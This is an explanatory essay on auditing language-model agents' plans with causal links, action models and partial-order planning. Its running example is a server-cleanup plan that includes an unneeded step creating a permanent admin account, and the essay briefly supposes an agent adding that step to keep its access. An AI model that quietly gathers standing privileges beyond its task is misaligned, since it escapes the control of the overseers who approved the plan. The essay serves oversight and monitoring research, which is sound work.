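# Auditing the plans of language model agents through explicit causal structure

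## Agent plans, and how classical planning records what each step is for

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or sends requests, and uses the results to choose its next call. Many agents also write a plan, a list of the steps they expect to take, either before they start or as they go. An overseer is the person or program that reviews an agent's plan or actions and can stop them. Auditing a plan means examining it before the agent acts, to find steps that would fail or have effects the overseer does not want. Once the agent has acted, it also leaves a trace, the record of what it did and what came back.

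A plan can cover a long job, and models are becoming capable of more of that work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. An overseer who reads the plan for a long job has to work out from the text why each step is there. Classical planning is the branch of AI in which programs compute sequences of actions from a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Its researchers have had a notation for recording what each step is for since the 1970s. The main element of this notation is the causal link, which records that one step makes true a condition needed by a later step or by the goal.

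### What agents show today

Several coding agents can submit a plan for approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can switch to a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code then blocks edits until the user approves the plan, unless the user has made bypassing permission checks available in that session. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send the agent back to planning, or approve the plan. The approval options include confirming each edit individually and starting auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. In auto mode, the plan may therefore be the last thing a person reads before the agent changes anything.

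GitHub (2026) describes much the same arrangement for its Copilot command-line agent, which asks clarifying questions, builds an implementation plan and shows it in a panel before writing code. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes Google's version, in which the agent can modify no files except its own plans. These controls determine when the agent may start making changes, but how well the plan explains the reason for each step still depends on what the model writes.

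To-do lists mainly track progress. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a tool named `update_plan` that stores an ordered list of steps and the completion status of each. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) explains that the list lets the model find its place again after the program has compressed a long conversation. In the tool's data format as of October 2025, each entry had two fields, the text of the step and a status (pending, in progress or completed), and the program rejected any entry with additional fields. The model could attach one free-text explanation to an update as a whole, but it could record a reason for an individual step only in the step's own text. The to-do items that Anthropic documents for Claude Code move through the same three statuses, and the agent can delete items it no longer needs.

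Both companies have recently made these lists optional. Codex has left `update_plan` off by default since the pre-release versions that began shipping on 31 August 2026. With the tool off, a plan that the user approved at the start does not change while the agent works. Anthropic supplies its task-tracking tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. An overseer who wants such a list has to ask for it. An agent that has a list can send it to the program through which the user works with the agent, using the format in Agent Client Protocol's *Agent Plan*.

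Some task lists also record dependencies. One example is Oh My OpenCode, a third-party project whose developers modelled its task tools on the behaviour they observed in Claude Code. Its tasks have the fields `blocks` and `blockedBy`, which record that one task must wait for another, but not why.

A small example shows what is missing. A server's disk is more than 90 per cent full, and a user asks an agent to bring it below 90 per cent and have the service running at the end. The agent proposes:

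1. Get an admin token
2. Stop the service
3. Archive the logs
4. Delete the logs
5. Start the service
6. Create a permanent admin account

Archiving comes after stopping the service, but the list doesn't show whether it has to. Deleting the logs has to come before the restart, because the deletion requires a stopped service, but the list doesn't show that either. The purpose of step 6 is even harder to tell. At the end of the list, it looks like tidying up after the restart. If the agent had put it second, straight after the token, it would look like preparation for stopping the service, even though it would do exactly the same thing. The agent could add "to simplify future maintenance", and free-text plans often contain such remarks, but this would only give the overseer a claim to believe or doubt, without connecting the account to anything else in the plan that a program could check.

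### States, steps and goals

Planners make those connections checkable by starting from conditions, which are statements about the world that are true or false at a given moment, such as `service_running`. A state is the set of conditions true at one moment, and planners usually treat any condition not in the set as false. A step is one action in a plan. Its preconditions are the conditions that must hold for the agent to carry it out, and its effects are the conditions it makes true or false. The action model is the written list of preconditions and effects for every action the agent can take.

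This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planning system and notation of the early 1970s. Its successor PDDL is now the standard input language for planners. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a PDDL description consists of a domain, which defines the kinds of objects and the actions, and a problem, which specifies the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

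The rule for carrying out a step takes one line. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of step a, add(a) for the conditions it makes true and del(a) for those it makes false. If every condition in pre(a) belongs to the current state s, the next state is

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

that is, remove the deleted conditions and then put in the added ones. If some precondition is missing from s, γ(s, a) has no value and the agent cannot carry out the step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the usual definition of a whole planning task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩: the states, the actions, the transition function just described, the initial state and the set of goal states. A plan is executable if each step is possible in the state that the previous step leaves behind. It is valid if, in addition, the last state belongs to G. The agents in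 that work see only a prose description of the task, while a formal model hidden from them decides whether their plans are correct.

In the server example the initial state is {`user_access`, `service_running`}, and a goal state is any state that contains both `disk_below_90` and `service_running`. The action model for the six steps is:

| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
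| a1 get admin token | `user_access` | `admin_token` | |
| a2 stop service | `admin_token`, `service_running` | `service_stopped` | `service_running` |
| a3 archive logs | `user_access` | `logs_archived` | |
| a4 delete logs | `logs_archived`, `service_stopped` | `disk_below_90` | `logs_on_disk` |
| a5 start service | `admin_token`, `service_stopped` | `service_running` | `service_stopped` |
| a6 create permanent admin account | `admin_token` | `standing_admin` | |

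When the steps are executed in order, a1 adds the token, and the state after a2 is {`user_access`, `admin_token`, `service_stopped`}. Then a3 adds `logs_archived` and a4 adds `disk_below_90`. After a5 the service runs again and both goal conditions hold. Then a6 adds `standing_admin` and deletes nothing, so the goal still holds. The plan is valid with or without a6, so a validator, a program that checks a plan against an action model (usually VAL for PDDL), would accept both versions. Checking validity is useful, but it does not show an overseer that the goal doesn't need a6.

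A goal of this kind also concerns only the final state, so the plan is valid even though it takes the service down halfway through. An overseer who wanted no interruption would have to make `service_running` a protected condition, which the agent must never make false whatever its goal, and a2 would then break that rule.

### Causal links and threats

A causal link has three parts: a producer, a condition and a consumer. The producer makes the condition true, and the consumer needs it. For example, a2 produces `service_stopped` and a4 consumes it, which planners write as an arrow from a2 to a4 with the condition as its label. To cover conditions that hold at the outset, planners add an artificial first step, "start", whose effects are the initial state. An artificial last step, "end", has the goal as its preconditions. The six real steps have nine preconditions between them and the goal has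 two, so the plan needs eleven links:

| | Producer | Condition | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | `user_access` | a1 get admin token |
| 2 | a1 get admin token | `admin_token` | a2 stop service |
| 3 | start | `service_running` | a2 stop service |
| 4 | start | `user_access` | a3 archive logs |
| 5 | a3 archive logs | `logs_archived` | a4 delete logs |
| 6 | a2 stop service | `service_stopped` | a4 delete logs |
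| 7 | a1 get admin token | `admin_token` | a5 start service |
| 8 | a2 stop service | `service_stopped` | a5 start service |
| 9 | a1 get admin token | `admin_token` | a6 create permanent admin account |
| 10 | a4 delete logs | `disk_below_90` | end |
| 11 | a5 start service | `service_running` | end |

An overseer can now look up what each step is for. The agent archives the logs and stops the service because deletion requires an archive (link 5) and a stopped service (link 6). `standing_admin` is missing from the condition column because no step needs it and the goal does not include it. The permanent account uses the admin token but contributes nothing to the plan.

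In planning, a subgoal is any condition that the agent brings about on the way to its goal. A dangerous subgoal is one the overseer would not want reached, such as lasting administrator access. An unsupported step, such as a6, is one from which no chain of causal links leads to the stated goal. The two ideas overlap here, but neither implies the other. A step that posts a progress message to a chat channel would also be unsupported, but nobody would mind it. An overseer might well worry about `admin_token`, even though three steps consume it and the plan cannot do without it.

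Purpose in this sense also depends on what someone has written down. Suppose the user wanted the disk to stay below 90 per cent next month as well, and a scheduled clean-up job needed its own account. If the description included that goal and that job, `standing_admin` would have a consumer, and the same plan would look entirely in order.

The link table also shows what `blocks` and `blockedBy` leave out. In a list with only those fields, neither a5 (the restart) nor a6 (the permanent account) blocks any other task, so the two look equally final and optional. Link 11 distinguishes them by recording that the goal consumes what a5 produces.

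Dependency fields also don't distinguish between two reasons for waiting. The restart, a5, has to wait for a2 because a2 supplies `service_stopped`. It has to wait for a4 because restarting the service makes `service_stopped` false, and a4 needs that condition to be true when it deletes the logs. Planners call this kind of conflict a threat. A step t threatens the link from producer p to consumer q with condition c if t makes c false and the plan's ordering permits p < t < q. Here a5 threatens link 6, and putting a4 before a5 removes the threat.

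### Partial order and least commitment

Once the reasons are recorded, a plan no longer has to be a list. A partial-order plan consists of steps, ordering constraints and causal links, and it fixes the order of two steps only where it records a reason for that order. In the example, the links put a1 before a2, a5 and a6, a2 before a4 and a5, and a3 before a4. The threat puts a4 before a5. No other constraints apply. The agent may archive the logs first, or between getting the token and stopping the service, and it may create the account any time after getting the token. Each complete sequence that the constraints permit is called a linearization, and the list the agent showed is one of several.

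Planners arrive at such plans through least commitment, the policy of leaving order and other choices open until the planner has to make them. Making these choices too early causes trouble when goals interfere with one another. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks in which completing either of two goals first gets in the way of the other. The server example has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the service is already running at the start, which satisfies half of the goal, and the agent has to stop it to achieve the other half.

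*Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) describes how a planner of this type starts with only the start and end steps, then adds steps, links and ordering constraints until every precondition has a link that nothing threatens. For the server, the list of open conditions starts with `disk_below_90` and `service_running`. Only a4 produces `disk_below_90`, so the planner adds a4 to the plan and its two preconditions to the list. To satisfy those, it adds a3 and a2, then a1 to provide the token a2 needs. For `service_running` at the end, the planner may first try a link from the start, where the condition already holds. But a2 deletes that condition and cannot come before the start or after the end, so no ordering can protect the link. The planner therefore drops the link and adds a5.

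`standing_admin` never appears among the open conditions in this procedure, so a planner working this way would never add a6. It adds a step only when something needs one of that step's effects. A language model can add any step that seems to belong, so causal links reveal more about its plan than about one that a classical planner built from links.

### How the idea developed

Earl Sacerdoti built the planner NOAH in 1974 on his idea that a plan under construction need not fix the order of its steps. Austin Tate introduced the causal link in NONLIN (1977) so that the program could tell when a new step interfered with an earlier decision. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), Chapman set out to copy NOAH and, after three misconceived attempts, had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He then designed a simpler planner, TWEAK, and proved it correct (its plans achieve the goal) and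 complete (it finds a plan if one exists). David McAllester and David Rosenblitt (1991) gave a compact version of the method, based on causal links and threats, that avoids examining the same partial plan twice. Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld's UCPOP (1992) extended this approach to richer actions, including those whose effects depend on the circumstances or apply to every object of some kind, such as a command that deletes all the files in a directory. Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst's Graphplan (1997) and, soon afterwards, planners that searched forward from state to state using automatically computed estimates of the distance to the goal solved much larger problems. Most researchers moved to these faster methods, although a forward search returns a sequence of actions without causal links.

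Partial-order planning remained in use in smaller areas, including hierarchical planning, where a program breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Researchers have also begun to apply it to language models. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) represents a candidate plan as sets of actions, causal links, ordering constraints and potential threats to those links. A symbolic module then checks the plan for threats and for errors in causal support and ordering, so that the system can repair it.

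This work aims to make plans correct and should not count as evidence that overseers catch more. The server plan shows that a step can pass correctness checks even when an overseer should catch it. The only precondition of a6 has a producer, and a6 deletes nothing, so it passes a check for missing support, bad orderings and threats.

### Other things that "causal" can mean

A causal graph in statistics differs from a set of causal links. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one to another means that intervening on the first would change the probability distribution of the second. Researchers justify these arrows with data and with assumptions about what they have not measured. A causal link comes from the action model and the plan alone, and it involves no probabilities. If the action model is wrong about what stopping the service does, link 6 is wrong too, even if it fits the plan.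 Planning researchers also use the term "causal graph" for a map of which state variables affect which others across a whole action model, regardless of any particular plan.

Causal links also differ from causes inside the model's network. Interpretability researchers alter a network's internal activations and watch how the output changes to find out which computations produced it. A causal link concerns the written plan. `standing_admin` has no consumer, so the plan, as described, reaches its goal without the account. The eleven links would be the same whether the model added a6 because administrators' guides often include such a step or because it was trying to keep its access.

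## Describing the agent's tools as preconditions and effects

All eleven links in the server example follow from its action model, so they are only as accurate as that table. Agents' tools rarely come with an action model. A tool normally has a name, a list of arguments and a few sentences of description, which is enough for a language model to call it. A person or program still has to work out what each call requires and what it changes.

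### From a manual page to an action

An agent would probably use the shell command `rm`, which deletes files, for step a4 (delete logs). *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) uses `rm` to show how much a command's behaviour varies with its options. Plain `rm path` deletes a file, and fails if the path is a directory or does not exist. With `-r`, it also deletes a directory and everything in it. With `-f` as well, it succeeds even when nothing exists at the path, so `rm -rf path` has almost no preconditions. A check for unmet preconditions will therefore rarely flag the most destructive form of the command.

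Other requirements come from the operating system. On Unix, deleting a file requires write permission on the directory that contains it. If a program still has the file open, deleting it removes the name immediately but frees the disk space only when the program closes the file. The agent therefore stops the service, which would otherwise keep its logs open. The requirement to archive a file before deleting it is local policy, since `rm` works just as well on unarchived files. Someone who writes the preconditions from the manual alone will miss it.

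Drew McDermott and colleagues designed PDDL in 1998 so that the planners in a competition could all read the same problems. In that language, plain `rm` with the house rule added becomes:

```
(:action rm
  :parameters (?f - file ?d - directory)
  :precondition (and (in ?f ?d)        ; the file exists
                     (can-write ?d)    ; permission on its directory
                     (archived ?f))    ; house rule
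  :effect (and (not (in ?f ?d))
               (when (not (held-open ?f))
                     (space-freed ?f))))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables, which the planner replaces with particular files and directories. Under `:effect`, a plain condition is an addition and `not` marks a deletion. The word `when` introduces a conditional effect, which occurs only if its own condition holds as the step begins.

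Step a4 is a coarser version of this action. It leaves out the file's existence and the permission, since both hold from the start, and replaces the conditional effect with a simple precondition, `service_stopped`. This makes the model easier to read but slightly wrong, because the space would also be freed if the agent deleted the logs first and then stopped the service. To allow that order, the author would have to keep the conditional effect and add a matching one to the action that stops the service.

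### What to write down

The author also has to decide how much one step should cover. A single `deploy` action whose effect is `new_version_running` leaves out the minutes when the service is down, while an action for every system call would give the overseer too much to review. It makes sense to split a step wherever the overseer cares about an intermediate condition or another step could interfere. Some steps are hard to split, though. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that booking a flight is one action for the caller but a workflow for the provider, with stages the caller cannot see.

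A general shell is harder to describe than any single command. The effects of `bash script.sh` depend on the script's contents, which the agent may have just written. A less detailed description can allow for this uncertainty. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool as pure (it only computes), read, write or destructive. They also record whether repeating a call changes anything further, and which resources the tool reads and writes. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. An argument whose value is unknown when the analysis runs becomes a wildcard that matches any resource of that kind.

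An open shell can change anything, so its effects would have to be listed as a wildcard, and it could break any causal link that spans it. This description is accurate, but it would let an overseer clear very little of the plan. A more practical model has separate actions for the common commands and either withholds the open shell or confines it to a sandbox. A sandboxed shell step can then be described as one that may change anything in the sandbox's directory and nothing outside it.

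Whatever the level of detail, a later check cannot find a condition that has no name in the model. At least four kinds deserve names even if no step needs them:

| What the overseer cares about | Possible name | Actions likely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials held | `admin_token` | obtaining, storing or revoking a key |
| Data copied out | `logs_outside_network` | uploads, emails, web requests |
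| Accounts created | `standing_admin` | account commands, installers |
| Logging on | `audit_log_on` | stopping services, editing configuration |

Unlike the other three, logging is usually on at the start and the danger is in deleting it, so the initial state has to include it. Naming credentials also shows that the agent still holds `admin_token` after the job is done, because no step in the server plan deletes it.

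### Engineers, language models and traces

An engineer who knows the system is the obvious person to write the descriptions, and the only one of the three candidates likely to know the house rules. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, describe a robot planning system that used PDDL written by an engineer to reject impossible steps proposed by a language model. They also warn that a complete description is often infeasible for a complex or unknown environment. For a fixed set of tools, the work can be modest. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that can hold back or reverse an agent's tool calls, and its descriptions of 20 tools took 331 lines of code. Engineers also make mistakes. Lamprou and colleagues found that existing handwritten descriptions of `ps`, `cp` and `grep` were wrong for some uses of those commands.

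A language model can translate documentation far faster, but the documentation is often poor. Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Among 10,831 MCP servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found 3,449 that gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 that didn't describe what a tool returns. MCP also lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov counted these marks on 98,291 tools. One publisher accounted for 45 per cent of the tools and filled in all four fields on each. Of the remaining tools, 47.2 per cent had no marks.

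The third source is traces of what a tool did when it ran. Caruca, a program by Lamprou and colleagues, combines traces with documentation and uses a language model only to turn a manual page into a list of options and argument types. Caruca then generates combinations of up to four options and pairs them with different arrangements of files, which came to 8.7 million cases for `rm`. It runs commands in a sandbox, records their system calls and compares the disk before and after. It derives the preconditions from the starting arrangement of files and the effects from the observed changes.

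Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands. The exception was `git`, which needs an existing repository that the generator does not create. Most of the reference specifications dealt with how commands process data and whether they can run in parallel, but 18 covered file-system preconditions and effects, and Caruca got all of those right. This is strong evidence that it works for ordinary commands, but the evidence does not extend to commands such as `xargs`, which runs whatever other command it receives, or to behaviour that depends on environment variables. The tracing also concentrates on file-system activity, so a command that uploads a file could look like one that only reads it.

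### How accurate model-written action models are

In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) had several language models write preconditions and effects for 100 synthetic tools, including calendar, email and file tools. They scored the results with F1, which is high only if a list has few wrong entries and few missing ones. Given the tools' documentation, the models averaged 1.00 on preconditions but 0.77 on effects. In one typical error, the models wrote that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event. When the models also had records of successful runs, with the state before and after each call, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on effects and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.99.

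The setup was favourable because the runs were simulated and the models' answers had to fit a fixed vocabulary of conditions, so no effect outside that vocabulary could appear. The format also has a field for what a tool produces but none for what it makes false, so descriptions like these can supply causal links but cannot reveal threats.

Standard planning problems do include deletions. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ten domains from planning competitions. They gave the language model each action's name, its typed parameters and a short description of the change it makes. A rule-based checker and a language model reviewed every action, then classical planners tried a sample problem and returned their errors as feedback. The finished domain models contained 98 per cent of the true preconditions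 with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 99 per cent with GPT-5-mini, and 97 per cent of the true effects with both. These figures do not account for any false conditions that the language model added.

Planners using the finished models solved 95 and 93 per cent of the test problems, up from 53 and 71 per cent when the language model wrote everything in one pass. But solving a problem in a generated model shows only that the goal is reachable in that model. In the Movie domain, the planners solved every problem although the generated models lacked 15 per cent of the true effects. *PDDLCoder* (2026) uses a benchmark of 23 domains to test whether the resulting plans can be carried out, and explicitly does not claim that the generated models are equivalent to the originals.

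Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, used a stricter test that compares plans in both directions. Let P be a sample of plans made with the true model and P′ a sample made with the generated one, and let V and V′ be all the plans valid in each. The score is

½ ( |P ∩ V′| / |P| + |P′ ∩ V| / |P′| )

The first term drops when the generated model forbids plans that would work, and the second drops when it allows plans that would fail. Across eight domains, several newly invented, GPT-5-mini averaged 54 per cent without feedback and 72 per cent with the best kind of feedback. It reached a perfect score in 17 of 160 trials without feedback and in at most 35 with it.

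The feedback came from two checks. In the first, a validator ran plans known to be good and reported where they failed in the generated model. The second used landmarks, which are sets of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one, and reported any plan that included no action from a given set.

These scores look much worse than the 97 per cent of effects that Liu and colleagues report. The domains and methods differ, but part of the gap arises because small error rates add up across a domain. A domain with 50 preconditions and effects that is 97 per cent complete still lacks one or two of them, and a single omission can invalidate many plans. For auditing, I would give the two-way score more weight, since an overseer relies on the whole model at once.

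### Omitted effects

The transition rule carries every condition forward unless the step's description deletes it. If a description doesn't mention logging, the step may leave logging alone, or nobody may have checked. Suppose step a2 stops the service, which also stops the program that forwards its audit log. The description of a2 should then delete `audit_log_on`. If it doesn't, the computed states show logging on throughout, and the plan passes even if the overseer has made `audit_log_on` a protected condition.

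Errors in an action model differ a good deal in how likely anyone is to notice them:

| What is missing | What the audit gets wrong | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition | The step looks possible when it is not | The step fails when the agent runs it |
| An addition that a later step needs | The plan looks broken | A planner or validator reports it |
| A deletion | A threat disappears, or a protected condition looks safe | A later step fails, if one needs the condition |
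| An addition that nothing needs | A side effect disappears from the plan | Possibly never |

Testing with planners mostly finds errors of the second kind. Provided that preconditions and goals ask only for things to be true, leaving out a deletion never makes a problem harder to solve, so a planner has no failure to report. Even the two-way test used by Oswald and colleagues would miss the last kind. If an installer also creates `standing_admin`, and no precondition or goal mentions that condition, exactly the same plans are valid with and without the effect. (An omitted effect of the archive step can also make an unsafe order look permissible.)

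*Atomix* tests what such errors do at run time by deliberately corrupting the tool descriptions, with 200 trials for each kind of error. Descriptions that covered too few resources led to 66 violations of the system's rules, and wrong effect types let 17 irreversible actions through. Descriptions that covered too much caused neither. Anyone describing a tool who is unsure whether it affects a resource should therefore include the resource and accept some false alarms.

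Some tools have effects that their descriptions omit. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with source code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found mismatches in 9.93 per cent, and about a quarter of those involved undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information to an outside service. Another 11.3 per cent of the tools had no description. If a language model faithfully translates an incomplete description into preconditions and effects, the translation will omit the same effects.

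How well a language model finds mismatches between a tool's description and its code depends on how the question is worded. On 400 hand-labelled pairs, a prompt asking whether description and code were consistent found only 47 per cent of the mismatches. A prompt asking whether they were inconsistent found them all, but 21 per cent of its reports were false alarms. A checker that used both prompts, with a third to settle disagreements, found 97 per cent with 4 per cent false alarms. The 97 per cent is probably too high for tools in general, because half of the sample came from pairs that the checker had already flagged. Of the 200 sampled pairs that it had passed, 5 were mismatched. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 400 mismatches among the roughly 15,000 pairs it passed in the full survey.

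Reading a tool's code and comparing the state before and after a run can both reveal effects that the documentation omits. Whoever writes the tool descriptions can also show gaps by entering "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each safety-relevant condition of every tool. Trofimov and Novikov similarly propose that tool descriptions distinguish established properties from assumed and unknown ones.

### When the world does not follow the model

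Even a complete action model assumes, as classical planning originally did, that the planner knows the whole initial state, that each step has exactly the effects listed, and that only the agent changes the world. These assumptions are reasonable for one agent in a fresh container, but all three can fail on the web or on a shared server.

An agent booking travel does not know which seats are free until it looks, but a model that follows the usual convention counts any unlisted condition as false, even if the agent has not checked it. Effects also become uncertain when a connection fails. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that pays an invoice and receives no confirmation. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never went through. Databases that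 take part in a shared transaction have recovery procedures for such cases, but an agent using an outside tool cannot learn the outcome unless the tool provides a way to check.

Other people and programs also change things. Two coding agents that start from the same file can publish incompatible versions of it. A supplier may act on an offer before the agent withdraws it, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did.

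Planning researchers have extended the classical model to cover many of these cases. A sensing step changes what the agent knows, and the plan can then branch on the result. An action with uncertain effects lists several possible outcomes, and a 2004 extension of PDDL lets the author attach probabilities to them. Another extension from that year covers events that happen at known times whatever the agent does, and one from 2012 covers several agents acting at once. In the invoice example, the payment action would have two possible outcomes, `invoice_paid` or no change. A sensing step would then check the payment's status, and the agent would pay again only on the unpaid branch.

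When a step's effects are uncertain, an auditor must count it as supporting a later step only if every possible outcome includes the condition the later step needs. The auditor must count it as a threat, or as creating an account, if any possible outcome would pose that threat or create an account. The same caution applies to other actors. For example, if someone else can restart the service, `service_stopped` is reliable only while the agent can keep it stopped.

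These extensions make plans longer because every uncertain outcome may need its own branch. They also depend on what the tools offer. MCP's standard marks have no field for describing how to check an outcome or undo an action. The protocol has an experimental feature that gives the caller a reference for checking on a long-running task, but the caller can lose the reference too if the connection fails. If a payment tool has no status query and no safe way to repeat a call, the plan has nothing to call for a sensing step. It should then stop after an unconfirmed payment and ask a person to check the account.

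## Obtaining the causal links of a plan

An action model describes what each step needs and changes, but it doesn't list which steps support which others. A partial-order planner records these causal links as it builds a plan. If the agent has already written the plan, a short program can compute them. The overseer can also ask the agent to state the links. This works without an action model, but the overseer then has nothing to check the answer against.

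### Links from a partial-order planner

The server example showed how a partial-order planner works backwards from its open conditions, the goal conditions and preconditions that no link supports yet. Written out in full, with its handling of threats and wrong choices, the procedure is:

```
steps = {start, end};  order = {start < end};  links = {}
open  = the goal conditions, each needed by "end"

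while open is not empty:
    take a condition c, needed by step q, from open
    choose a step p that makes c true (already in the plan, or new)
    record the link p --c--> q and the ordering p < q
    if p is new: place it between start and end,
                 and add its preconditions to open
    for every step t that threatens a link from p' to q':
        choose t < p'  or  q' < t
    if a choice has no workable option: go back to an earlier choice
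```

Each "choose" may turn out wrong, so the planner must be able to backtrack to it. The planner never has to backtrack over which open condition it took first, because it must deal with all of them eventually. A good order can still save a lot of searching.

In the server example, the first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Open condition | Needed by | Producer | New orderings from threats |
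|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `disk_below_90` | end | a4 delete logs (new) | none |
| 2 | `service_stopped` | a4 | a2 stop service (new) | none |
| 3 | `service_running` | end | a5 start service (new) | a2 < a5, a4 < a5 |
| 4 | `service_stopped` | a5 | a2 (already in the plan) | none |

Round 3 settles most of the order. Stopping the service (a2) would undo the restart (a5), so a2 must come before a5, since nothing can come after the end. The restart also threatens the link from a2 to a4, and because it can't come before a2, it must come after a4. Six more rounds add a1 and a3 and support the remaining preconditions. The finished plan has ten links, which are those in the earlier table without link 9, which supplied the admin token to the unneeded a6.

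The bookkeeping in each round takes little computation, since the planner compares a new link with every step and a new step with every link. Wrong choices make the method slow. With b options at each of n choices, the planner may have to examine about bⁿ partial plans. Nearly every condition in the server example has only one possible producer, but two options at each of 30 choices would give about a billion combinations.

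In return, the planner records a reason for every step it adds. However, the overseer gets the planner's plan, which may differ from what the agent would have done. This approach suits systems in which the language model only translates a request into a goal and a classical planner builds the plan, but it can't explain a list of steps that the agent wrote itself.

### Links from a finished plan

For the agent's own list, a simpler program is enough. It puts "start" before the list and "end" after it. For each precondition, it then searches backward for the last step that changed the condition:

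```
for each step q, including end, and each precondition c of q:
    for each earlier step p, from the nearest back to start:
        if p makes c true:   record the link p --c--> q; stop searching
        if p makes c false:  report c as unsupported; stop searching
    if the search finds neither: report c as unsupported

for each pair of steps i, j with i earlier in the list:
    keep "i before j" if
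        a link runs from i to j, or
        i needs a condition that j makes false, or
        i makes false a condition that j supplies through a link
drop every other ordering, unless the kept ones imply it
```

The restart, a5, needs `service_stopped`. The program searches backward from a5, passes a4 and a3, which don't change that condition, and stops at a2, which makes it true. This gives link 8. Repeating the search for every other precondition and goal condition completes the table of eleven links. This time the table includes link 9, because the program takes the agent's steps as given.

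*Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* labels the three reasons for keeping an ordering as producer–consumer, consumer–threat and threat–producer. In the server plan, archiving before deletion is producer–consumer, deletion before the restart is consumer–threat, and stopping the service before the restart is both producer–consumer and threat–producer. If the program stores these labels, an overseer can look up why one step must come before another.

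For a plan with n steps and at most p preconditions or effects per step, both parts of the program need on the order of n²p lookups. If the plan has 100 steps with five preconditions each, the search for links takes fewer than 50,000 lookups, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second.

Planning researchers call this general method explanation-based order generalization. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2024) describes a version that chooses the earliest possible producer instead of the latest, because this tends to leave fewer unnecessary orderings. The server plan has the same links under both rules, but they would differ if the agent renewed its admin token just before the restart. The backward search would choose the renewal as the token's producer, while the earliest-producer rule would choose a1 and leave the renewal without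 a consumer. The choice of producer can therefore make a redundant step look necessary.

When a link relies on a conditional effect, the program also has to trace the effect's condition back to a producer. For example, `rm` frees disk space only if the file is closed, so a link that relies on that space also relies on the file being closed. An extension that Noor and Siddiqui published in 2022 traces these conditions. It also keeps an ordering when one step prevents another step's conditional effect from breaking a link.

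When a good action model exists, computing the links is the most practical approach, because it examines the plan the agent proposed. Someone must first match each line of the agent's text to an action in the model. The program also finds only one adequate explanation of the plan, and the agent may have had a different reason for a step.

### Removing more of the order

The basic program can leave orderings that a more thorough method would remove. Finding the version of a plan with the fewest orderings is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every plan. In September 2026, *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* compared several approaches on 3,345 plans from 46 competition domains. Its main measure, flex, is the share of step pairs that have no fixed order. In the server plan, 6 of the 15 pairs have no fixed order, so flex is 0.4.

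| Method | What it can change | Mean flex | Mean time per plan | Plans solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order generalization | orderings | 0.247 | 1.06 s | all |
| Minimum reordering | orderings; removes redundant steps | 0.247 | 29.3 s | 81.4% |
| Minimum reordering with new arguments | as above, plus the objects that steps act on | 0.249 | 58.8 s | 47.8% |
| Block deordering | orderings; groups steps into blocks | 0.339 | 44.0 s | all |
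| Block substitution | as block deordering, plus replacement of whole blocks | 0.341 | 47.4 s | all |

Both minimum-reordering methods translate the plan into a logic problem in which every precondition must have a safe link and a solution earns credit for each ordering it leaves out. When a method failed on a plan, the comparison used the flex from order generalization instead. This fallback does not explain the poor averages, because the version with new arguments would have gained only about 0.004 per solved plan even if its entire gain came from the 47.8 per cent of plans it solved. However, the plans it failed on may have had more room for improvement.

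Block deordering does better because it can move several steps as a unit. Noor and Siddiqui give the example of a lift that carries one passenger up from the second floor, returns, and then fetches another passenger from the first floor. The plan has nine steps, and order generalization cannot leave any two unordered. But each trip begins and ends with the lift on the second floor, so the trips can happen in either order. Grouping each trip into a block of four steps raises flex from 0 to 0.44.

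That number overstates how freely the plan's steps can be ordered. Steps from different blocks cannot be interleaved, so the lift plan permits only two complete sequences. The server plan has a lower flex but permits 14. Part of block deordering's advantage in the table comes from this way of counting.

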